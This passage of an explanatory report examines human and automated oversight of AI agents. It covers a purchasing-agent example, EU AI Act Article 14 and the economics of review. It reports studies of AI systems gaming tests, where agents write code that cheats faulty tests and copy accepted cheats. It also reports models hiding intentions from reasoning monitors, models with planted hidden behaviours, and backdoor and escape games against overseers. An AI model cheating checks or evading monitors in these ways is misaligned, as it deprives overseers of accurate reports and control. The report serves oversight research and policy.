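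In Debate and Wargames, smarter Guards did better, but smarter Houdinis did not. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster than Guards as ability increased. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

The estimates in the table already account for chains of overseers. In a chain, a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, instead of one much stronger. If that goes well, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on. The gap in strength is smaller at each step, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

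Whether a chain helps depends on the game. The table below applies the formula to two games with a total gap of 400 points, assuming that both sides' skill rises point for point with general ability. When a Guard and a Houdini have equal ability, each wins half the time in the even game, while the Guard has a 400-point advantage in the other.

| Links in the chain | Even game | Game that favours the Guard |
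|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

When overseers and the systems they check are evenly matched, linking them in a chain, with each one checking the next, makes oversight less likely to succeed. A chain helps when the task favours the overseer, but only up to a point, because each extra link is another chance to fail. So a company can't make up for a weak method of oversight by applying it more times, and first needs tasks on which checking is easier than deceiving.

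In such a chain, people directly oversee only the first model. If any link fails, they may be relying on reports from a model that nobody has reliably checked. The multiplication also assumes that links fail independently, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

The percentages don't apply to real oversight because all the Guards were AI models, the Houdinis were acting on instructions, and a simulated escape is much easier than a real one. The games also pit the overseer against a model that is trying to win, whereas a purchasing agent that misunderstands "reliability" isn't trying to fool anyone. An honest agent may be much easier to oversee, but the experiments didn't test that.

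### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A reasoning monitor is another model that reads this text and flags anything worrying for a person to look at. The reasoning can reveal why an agent made a choice, which the finished work often doesn't show.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for overseeing a model effectively by reading its written reasoning. The model must need written reasoning for difficult tasks, and it must write in language that people can read. The text must reflect how the model reached its answer, and the monitor must recognise problems in it. Finally, reading the reasoning must catch more problems than watching the agent's actions would.

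*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one way to test whether a model's reasoning shows what influenced its behaviour. Researchers change something in the model's instructions and see whether its behaviour changes. Then they check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change mattered. For example, they might tell a purchasing agent that the director likes a certain supplier. If the agent then picks that supplier more often, its reasoning should mention the director's preference so that a monitor can detect the influence.

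Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, but newer models need less of it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Davies and Bearman add that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind has also said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, although Argon's reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

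Although Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found it less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. Monitors can still be valuable. OpenAI has said its monitor would probably have caught the agents involved in the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face if the monitor had been running at the time. But a company that relies on a monitor should test it again whenever it changes models, because results from the old model may not hold for the new one.

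Developers can also accidentally make a model's reasoning less useful. If they penalise the model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out without changing what it does. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that reasoning can also become harder to monitor when the training reward doesn't match what developers want.

Companies are difficult to compare because they use different tests. Davies and Bearman propose one measure for each of their five conditions and find that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five. Each measure has been reported by at least one of the three, so fuller reporting is possible.

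Customers may also be unable to see the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives them only summaries, while Anthropic can provide the full text, a summary or neither. Google shows the reasoning in its online console, but software that connects directly to the model gets only a coded signature. The manufacturer's monitor might therefore have to rely on a summary that omits the relevant sentence.

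Someone also has to interpret what the monitor flags. A flagged line such as "Delivery records incomplete, use the last 90 days" could be a sensible shortcut or a serious mistake, and the buyer has to know which suppliers have seasonal problems to tell the difference.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally. If their methods worked well enough, people could see what influenced an answer even when the model's written reasoning left it out. This requires tools that identify what the model is representing and show which of those representations affected the answer.

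Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether three such tools help predict behaviour. They first looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary use and ran experiments to find its causes. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function that generated random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

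Another AI model then had to predict whether changes like this would alter the behaviour, using either the original conversation alone or the conversation and one of the three interpretability tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. They usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the feature caused the behaviour.

Interpretability has done better at finding behaviour that researchers planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. Interpretability tools raised success from about 40% to 47% on an easier group of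 models, but made almost no difference on a harder group. The most effective tool used a second model to generate many different prompts, and the investigator succeeded 58% of the time with it across all the models.

Both studies used fairly small models whose internals anyone can inspect, so the tools may work better or worse on the strongest models. For now, a manufacturer has little reason to rely on interpretability, and it usually can't look inside a model it rents over the internet.

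The company could instead run experiments like Karvonen's, which cost only $1 to $2 per investigation. To find out whether its agent considered reliability, it could change the suppliers' delivery records and have the agent choose again. If the agent still picks a supplier whose record is now terrible, reliability probably didn't count for much. The company would need to run each version several times, since models don't always give the same answer twice. Someone would also have to think of the right thing to change.

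### Checking the purchasing agent's 10% saving

Suppose the purchasing agent replaces 12 suppliers and reports that it has cut spending from $5 million to $4.5 million "without harming reliability". The report has four problems that the director doesn't know about. The table shows how three of the methods might deal with them.

| Problem | Decomposition | Critic | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
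| $150,000 of the saving comes from orders postponed until after the reporting period | An accountant finds it by comparing spending on the same quantity of goods | Finds it if it has the order records | May show that the agent postponed the orders to reach its target |
| The agent counted late deliveries but ignored defective parts | An engineer finds it if part quality is on the list | May object that the report contains no defect figures | May show that the agent decided to leave defects out |
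| Nine of the new suppliers ship through the same port | Easy to miss if people review each supplier separately | May notice it by comparing all the suppliers | Misses it if the agent never considered ports |
| One new supplier will be late 4% of the time, compared with 2% for the old one | Shows only that none of its 40 deliveries so far was late | May object that 40 deliveries are too few | Shows what the agent assumed, not what will happen |

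The methods work best together here because they use different evidence. The accountant can establish that the real saving is $350,000, or 7%, without knowing why the agent postponed the orders. The monitor may reveal why, but the agent's reasoning can't show what the company would have spent otherwise. The critic is the most likely to detect the shared port, but it may also raise 20 weaker objections, and someone has to decide which to investigate.

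None of these tools would show the director that the agent has offended a small local supplier that only an experienced buyer knows to protect, so the director would have to ask the buyer.

No one can settle the fourth problem yet either. A supplier that is late 4% of the time has about a one in five chance of making 40 deliveries without a delay, so the new supplier's perfect record proves little. The director can accept the 7% saving now, ask for defect figures and a second shipping route, and keep the old supplier available until there are enough deliveries to compare the two.

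## Do better tools reduce the need for people?

Even with a critic, a reasoning monitor and an accountant's check, the director had to decide which objections to investigate and whether to accept a 7% saving. Researchers disagree about whether better tools would leave her with less to do.

### Four answers

The boldest case for replacing people concerns code review, where one programmer usually reads another's changes before they go live. Review takes developers at large organisations 10 to 15% of their working hours. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should take over the job. An agent can write hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle error, and a human reviewer tends to approve them because the code looks right and the tests pass. Agents also write faster than people can read, so the queue grows and each change gets less attention. Monperrus would have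 an independent agent review every change, and keep people for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

Monperrus makes a better case against human review than for its replacement. The paper reports no new experiment and relies partly on evidence that agents can fix real software problems, which is a different skill from noticing that someone else's fix is wrong. It also cites studies that found AI review comments about as good as those of trained reviewers.

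Others think people's capacity to check agents' work must grow along with the tools. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat checking as the scarce resource in an economy full of agents. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of doing a task, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking can fall. Agents can then do more work that nobody can afford to verify, and companies still profit from deploying it. Catalini and colleagues think that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two may miss the same things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also call for better tools and perhaps more human involvement, and Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the needs of overseers the same weight as the capabilities of agents.

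This is a theory rather than a measurement. Lean is an exception, because software does nearly all the checking of a proof. How general the bottleneck is depends on how many other goals can be checked that way.

A different answer is that people should set goals and limits for agents and inspect their work, rather than judge single actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving every reply would save her little time, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may learn too late that the agent has shared unpublished work. They propose that she write down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her, then inspect its logs and revise the rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)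 similarly recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

Managers already delegate to employees in a similar way. But Baum and colleagues point out that employees pick up unspoken expectations through training and conversation, while an agent may need them in writing. This weakens the proposal, because people often can't write down everything they want from a complex goal. For example, the manufacturer probably wouldn't think to write a rule about the small local supplier until the agent had offended it.

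Some researchers think that neither people nor tools are enough for certain agents. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that agents capable of long-term planning have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable ones. It proposes banning developers from building such agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that developers can give much stronger safety assurances for narrow systems that lack expertise in areas such as persuasion and hacking.

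*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that guardrails cover only what people thought of, and that an agent can create processes outside them. This argument also applies to a purchasing agent, though such an agent is very different from the systems that worry Cohen and colleagues.

In practice, Monperrus and Baum et al. would give people similar jobs. Monperrus expects developers to spend their time specifying what they want and stepping in when the stakes are high. The sharper disagreement is over whether a person adds anything by reviewing work that a tool has already checked.

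### What people add to an automated check

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers allows a rough calculation, because the automated check judged the same dangerous commands that the testers saw. The published totals imply the following split:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

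If either the tester or the check could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Having a person review every command would therefore have raised the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

The gain is small mainly because the testers caught so little. But they also did worse than usual on the commands the check missed. If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 commands (13.6%). They refused six, and chance alone would produce six or fewer refusals less than 1% of the time. Some of the commands were probably hard for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

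Adding more checkers may not help if they share blind spots like this. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of bad orders. If their errors are independent, only 1% of bad orders get past both, which would meet the manufacturer's target. If they miss the same orders, 10% still get through.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains why this is likely when one AI model reviews another's code. Models from the same family share much of their training. A reviewer that sees only the code can also judge only whether the code is consistent with itself, not whether it does what people wanted.

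Different AI reviewers miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This should worry a company, because leaving out defect figures is one of the easiest ways for a purchasing report to mislead. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when a company combines reviewers.

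People and AI reviewers may complement each other better on larger questions. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared their comments on scientific papers and found that people raised more of the abstract, high-level concerns, while AI systems raised more of the concrete technical ones. The comparison does not show whether the comments were right, but it gives some reason to expect people to add more when they review a plan than when they review a command.

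Anthropic's figures don't show whether better tools reduce the need for people, because they cover only single commands. Users often reject plans, but that doesn't show how many bad plans they catch. To test this properly, researchers would plant bad plans and record which ones people notice after an AI reviewer has approved them.

### When a review is worth its cost

A catch rate alone can't tell a company whether to pay for a review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) compares the expected loss from accepting a result immediately with the cost of a review plus the loss from errors that remain after it. For a reviewer who catches a fixed share of errors and creates no new ones, this simplifies to a short rule. Review pays when

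chance of harm × size of harm × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of review.

Suppose a bad order would cost the manufacturer $50,000, and a buyer whose time costs $60 an hour needs 15 minutes to review an order, so each review costs $15. If 1% of orders are bad and she catches 13.6% of them, as the testers did with dangerous commands, each review is worth 0.01 × $50,000 × 0.136 = $68. She should review the orders, even though she misses most of the bad ones. If only 0.01% are bad, each review is worth $0.68, and she should spend her time on something else. Reviewing breaks even when about one order in 450 is bad.

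Now suppose an automated check screens the orders before she does and performs as well as Anthropic's did on commands. The share of bad orders falls from 1% to 0.11%, and she catches only about 5% of those that remain. Her review is then worth $2.85 but costs $15, so on these numbers Monperrus is right and the company should stop paying for it.

But an AI critic that helps her find errors has the opposite effect. If it raised her catch rate on the remaining bad orders to 50%, each review would be worth about $28, which is again more than it costs. So tools that prevent errors leave people with less to find, while tools that help people find errors can make more of their reviews worthwhile. People who disagree about the effects of better tools often have different tools in mind.

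*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) extends this reasoning to how long a reviewer should spend on each draft. In its example, an error in an agent's draft takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to fix, but 600 minutes to deal with if nobody finds it in time. Checking saves time on average only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% contain an error, and for less than a minute if 1% do.

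In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the reviewer stops when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute. A better agent therefore saves her time without making the final work more accurate, until the agent is so good that she stops checking altogether. Halving the time it takes to find an error would halve the share of errors that get through. These exact results depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, which no study has tested on people reviewing agents.

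The reviewer also needs to know how reliable the agent is to make this calculation. If the agent is fairly unreliable, a reviewer who underestimates its error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors leave the company more than half an hour worse off overall. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only about seven minutes. Lijo tested the effect of understating the error rate to an AI reviewer that was checking briefs against company filings. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

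Before a company can safely stop checking, it needs evidence that the agent is good enough. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, it would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. The Singapore Consensus recommends graduated autonomy, in which approval requirements loosen as an agent shows that it is reliable. People therefore have to check the agent's work first, and they may have to repeat much of that checking when the company changes the model or the task.

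### Why complex goals favour fewer but deeper reviews

A more complex goal changes every part of the review rule. The agent has more choices to make, so it is more likely to go wrong somewhere, though most individual actions may still be harmless. A bad choice can do more harm, and reviewers are less likely to catch it.

Reviews also take more effort as agents take on more complex goals. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated companies, points out that checking figures copied from a form takes much less effort than copying them. When the work is mostly judgment, checking it can take nearly as much effort as making the decision.

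Suppose the purchasing agent chooses ten suppliers and places 30 orders with each. Each supplier has a 5% chance of being a bad choice, and a bad choice costs $50,000. The buyer has ten hours to review the agent's work, at a total cost of $600. She can spend two minutes on each order or an hour on each supplier.

| | 300 orders, two minutes each | Ten suppliers, one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad choices she catches | 10% | 50% |
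| Expected harm avoided | $2,500 | $12,500 |

The catch rates are invented, but the difference between them is plausible. An order to a bad supplier looks much like an order to a good one, so reading 30 of them reveals little more than reading one. In an hour, the buyer can call a previous customer or ask an engineer about the steel. At these stakes, spending an hour on one supplier would pay for itself if she caught 2.4% of bad choices.

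When the harm comes from a single action, software that checks every action works better than a long human review. An hour spent reviewing a supplier's record won't reveal that the agent later typed one wrong digit in the supplier's account number. The company should have software compare every payment with a verified list of accounts.

Reviewing only the big decisions can also let small errors build on each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making unreviewed actions more harmful when they follow other unreviewed actions. In its example, the expected harm from one isolated action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, so the simple rule of comparing the two would lead to no reviews. When errors can spread, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The parameters are illustrative, but the model gives a good reason to check some routine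 orders as well as the supplier choices.

Deeper review also has a limit. To check a plan to "improve our supply chain" properly, the director might have to study the suppliers, work out what she wants and compare the alternatives, which is most of the work of planning. She could instead ask the agent to gather evidence and set out options, then choose among them herself.

### Irreversible harm and accountability

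The rule works less well when a mistake is catastrophic and permanent. Suppose an order for the wrong steel has a 0.01% chance of causing a $50 million recall, which is an expected harm of $5,000. A $15 review that catches 13.6% of such orders prevents $680 of that harm, so it is easily worthwhile under the rule. But $4,320 of expected harm remains, so if the cheaper steel saves only $1,000, the company shouldn't place the order even with a review.

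The rule compares review with no review and leaves out the option of making the action impossible. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that neither review nor the ability to undo actions can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. A review before the action can still stop some of that harm, but nobody can repair what the reviewer misses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work against an agent's irreversible actions.

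Averages are also a poor guide to losses a company can't survive. If a $50 million recall would bankrupt the manufacturer, it can't count on gains from other orders to offset the loss, even if the expected loss is only $5,000. And if the wrong steel could kill someone, the company can't justify the order simply by putting a price on the death.

Accountability is a different kind of exception. Following the rule would mean removing a reviewer who never catches an error, but she may be there to answer for decisions. Suppose the agent recommends ending a contract with a supplier that employs half of a small town. Even if the figures are correct, somebody has to decide whether the saving justifies the damage. The people who lose their jobs can reasonably expect a person to explain the decision and to have had the power to make a different one.

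Baum and colleagues defend a principle they call "strict moral answerability". Whoever puts an agent to work must answer for what it does, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. She doesn't necessarily take all the blame, however. They distinguish failures in specifying the limits, translating them for the system, complying with them and inspecting the results, and responsibility may lie in a different place for each.

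Accountability doesn't require her to approve every action. She can answer for the agent's routine orders if she set sensible limits and inspected the results. Accountability is still a good reason for people to make a few decisions themselves, regardless of how many errors they catch.

### Who checks the checkers?

If AI models take over routine reviews, somebody has to know whether those reviews still work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that agents that monitor other agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that finding a problem doesn't by itself prevent it. An experiment on teams of agents shows that a checker can do its job almost perfectly and still leave a serious problem.

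In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer whenever it received the test's input. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task properly. Vaid ran about 20,000 agents across 17 experiments with six commercial models.

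Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' work, where an automated check marked work "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single wrong approval could therefore lead most of a team to cheat.

Vaid then replaced the automated check with an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, a miss rate of 0.6%, which would satisfy the manufacturer. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record also cheated, even though nearly all the cheats were marked "rejected". A miss rate measures how much bad work a checker approves, but not how rejected work affects agents who can still read it.

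That result doesn't show how much of the cheating came from seeing the cheats, because the experiment had no comparison group of agents who saw none. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents who had seen no cheat broke the rule after being told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The evidence that accepted cheats spread is much stronger, because Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label.

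Honest agents could slow the spread by speaking up early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one marked "accepted" in the record. When the record also showed that an audit had overturned the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

The choice of model mattered even more than the warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages may be very different for purchasing agents. But any team that learns from a shared record could have the same problem. For example, one purchasing agent might split a large purchase to stay under the spending limit,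 and others might copy the order because the record shows it as "approved".

Sometimes a person outside the team catches what its safeguards let through. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which an agent proposed an unsanctioned change and a human reviewer refused it. The report cautions that several outcomes depended on people's vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

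Another AI checker can help in the same way if it has evidence that the agents lack or can't influence. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The manufacturer could use the warehouse's inspection records as a similar test, as long as the purchasing agents can't edit them. A buyer could also plant a few bad orders each month to measure how many the checkers catch. The buyer would keep the planted orders and the checkers' verdicts out of the record that the purchasing agents read.

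## What would governance by human review look like?

The buyer in these examples reviews orders because her company has decided the review is worth the money. Under governance by human review, the law would require people to approve or supervise what AI agents do, whether or not the company thought it worthwhile. The most detailed rules of this kind are in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024.

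### What Article 14 requires

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in some products that already need safety approval, and AI for certain uses in eight listed areas, such as hiring, education, policing and the courts. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk. The manufacturer's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, while an agent that screens its job applicants probably is. The boundary is often unclear. Experts who tried to classify 106 uses of AI could not reach a firm answer for nearly 40% of them.

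The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text of the rules on human oversight. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. Overseers must be able to:

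- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

None of the five requirements obliges anyone to approve particular actions, so a company could meet them all with an agent that works all day while one trained person watches.

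Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which typically means identifying people from a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. But the rule also blocks more correct matches. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, again independently, at least one of them will reject almost 10%.

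Two people who look at the same blurred photograph are unlikely to make independent errors, though, especially if both trust the software. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest.

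The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Neither article limits how many decisions a reviewer can make in a day or sets how long each should take.

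### When the duties begin

Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a few weeks earlier EU lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms.

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
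|---|---|
| AI for the listed uses, such as hiring and policing | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by then | Only if their design changes significantly |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14. A developer that releases a hiring agent in November 2027 could avoid it for years, as long as the agent serves private companies and its design doesn't change significantly. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, so how long this exemption lasts may depend on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

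AI in machinery is now regulated separately. The Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

### Where the Act fits agents badly

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14 assumes control that people rarely have over agents. Overseers are supposed to follow the system's actions as they happen, and to halt or reverse them. But agents work much faster than people and can hand tasks to subagents. Suppose the purchasing agent runs ten subagents, and each takes an action every 30 seconds. That is 1,200 actions an hour, so a single supervisor would have three seconds to review each one.

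An automatic emergency stop could react faster than a human reviewer, but someone has to specify beforehand what should trigger it, which people often can't do for an agent in a new situation.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the buyer presses the button after the agent has ended the old bolt contract but before it has signed the new one, the factory has no bolt supplier. A developer could prevent this by having the agent sign the new contract first. But someone would have to think of such precautions for every kind of task, and some actions can't be undone, whatever order the steps are in. For example, once the agent has emailed a confidential price to a competitor, nobody can make it secret again.

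The paper also criticises how the Act divides responsibility. Providers have to specify oversight measures, but in the paper's reading, the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to carry them out. This reading may be too pessimistic, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and refers to their freedom to organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording suggests lawmakers expected deployers to implement the measures, although a company could still argue about how much it has to do.

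Providers may have trouble specifying good measures. Many build their agents on another company's model, and the paper argues that the Act doesn't require model developers to disclose enough about how their models behave.

The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for deployers, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A European who asked an agent to get him into a full gym class would have no duty under the Act to supervise it, even if it removed a stranger from the waitlist.

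### What a serious mandate would need

A company can easily appear to meet a rule that reviewers must be "competent". On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux, who studies how to make human oversight work, described a company that gives its overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box to say that it has instructed her. The company would have to test her afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked. Laux acknowledged that testing is slower and more expensive than a checklist.

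A more demanding law could limit each reviewer's workload. For example, it could allow 40 decisions a day and require the company to pay for ten minutes on each, for a total of six hours and 40 minutes, or most of a working day. A company with 2,000 actions a day to review would then need 50 reviewers, so it would have a strong reason to redesign its agents' work so that fewer actions needed review. It would also be tempted to bundle 30 orders into one request, so the law would have to define what counts as one decision. The minimum time would be even easier to evade if software enforced it with a timer, since a reviewer could leave the request open and do something else. Inspectors would do better to compare the hours a company pays for with the number of decisions its reviewers make.

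Reviewers also need to keep up their skills in the work the agent now does. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes regular practice without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. If the buyer chose suppliers herself one day a month, it would take about 5% of her working time. The article also recommends that rules require people to demonstrate they can override the system, since their presence alone is little proof that they can.

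Reviewers have to be able to use their power to stop work. If the company judges the buyer by how many orders she processes, she is allowed to pause the agent but has a good reason not to. The law could forbid approval targets and protect reviewers who stop work in good faith, even when the agent turns out to have been right.

Planting errors for reviewers to find would show whether the review works. Confirming a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 planted errors. That is too many for one buyer, but a team of 20 reviewers could cover them in a year if each received 15. The result would be the team's average, so it could hide one very poor reviewer among 19 good ones.

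The tests should also include sound work that looks suspicious, because reviewers can make decisions worse by overruling a system. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrule algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which has raised detention rates.

Finally, reviewers need protection from blame for failures they could not have prevented. Laux describes this problem using Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", and gives the example of two Boeing crashes in which people first blamed the pilots, before it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down. A law could make the company liable when a reviewer followed the procedure and had no reasonable way to detect the problem. She would still be responsible for approving orders she never opened. Making the company liable would also give it a financial reason to provide reviewers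 with enough time and information.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Green thinks requirements for human oversight can do more harm than having none. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a decision. He examined 41 laws and policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

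He finds that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also finds that a ban on "solely" automated decisions is especially weak, because an agency can avoid it by having someone sign off on each one. Calls for "meaningful" oversight are a response to this problem, but none of the seven documents defines the term precisely.

The other flaw follows from people's poor performance. If everyone assumes that a person will catch the mistakes, a faulty system looks acceptable, and its developers and the officials who chose it face less scrutiny. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county claimed that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers were willing to use discretion. Wisconsin's supreme court similarly allowed judges to consider algorithmic risk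 scores in sentencing, on the grounds that they could use discretion. Laux adds that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human oversees it, whether or not that person does it well.

The evidence is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. He cites an evaluation in which Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Whether oversight works evidently depends on where it is used, which strengthens the case for his alternative.

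Green calls this alternative "institutional oversight". Before a government agency can use an algorithm in important decisions, it must explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency shouldn't use it, even with a person checking. The agency then publishes this explanation and evidence, and can't use the algorithm until the proposal has passed a democratic review.

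A city that wants an agent to handle benefit claims would have to test its staff on planted errors and show the public the results before the agent decides anything. That is much better than assuming staff will catch mistakes. But developers update agents every few months, so a review that takes a year could approve a system that no longer exists. The city would need to repeat the tests after major updates, but not the whole public process. Public approval would also be excessive for most private uses, such as a manufacturer using an agent to buy bolts, though the manufacturer could still be required to have evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

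### Would companies pay for oversight without a mandate?

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic objected to rules that would make people approve every action. It argued that such rules would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer, and that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor agents and step in. Anthropic sells agents, which are worth more to customers when they need less supervision, but its objection is still a good one because the testers in its study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The objection barely applies to Article 14, which requires roughly what Anthropic recommends.

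The reply is that companies won't pay for good oversight unless they have to, because they buy agents to save labour. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent. Companies have the least reason to pay for oversight when other people bear the harm.

In the earlier example, a $15 review prevented an average of $68 in damage. But if customers bear $40,000 of the $50,000 damage from each bad order, the company saves only $13.60 per review, less than the review costs, so it will skip the review. Making the company liable for the full $50,000 would also fix this without requiring any reviews, provided that customers could prove their losses and the company could pay.

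Both sides could accept a law that required companies to fund oversight and show that it works, but not to have a person approve every action. Such a law would be harder to enforce than an approval requirement. An inspector can confirm in minutes that an agent asks for approval, but needs test results to tell whether a supervisor would notice a serious mistake. Regulators with small budgets may therefore prefer to require approval, even if that achieves less.

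### The Maven system and the Minab school strike

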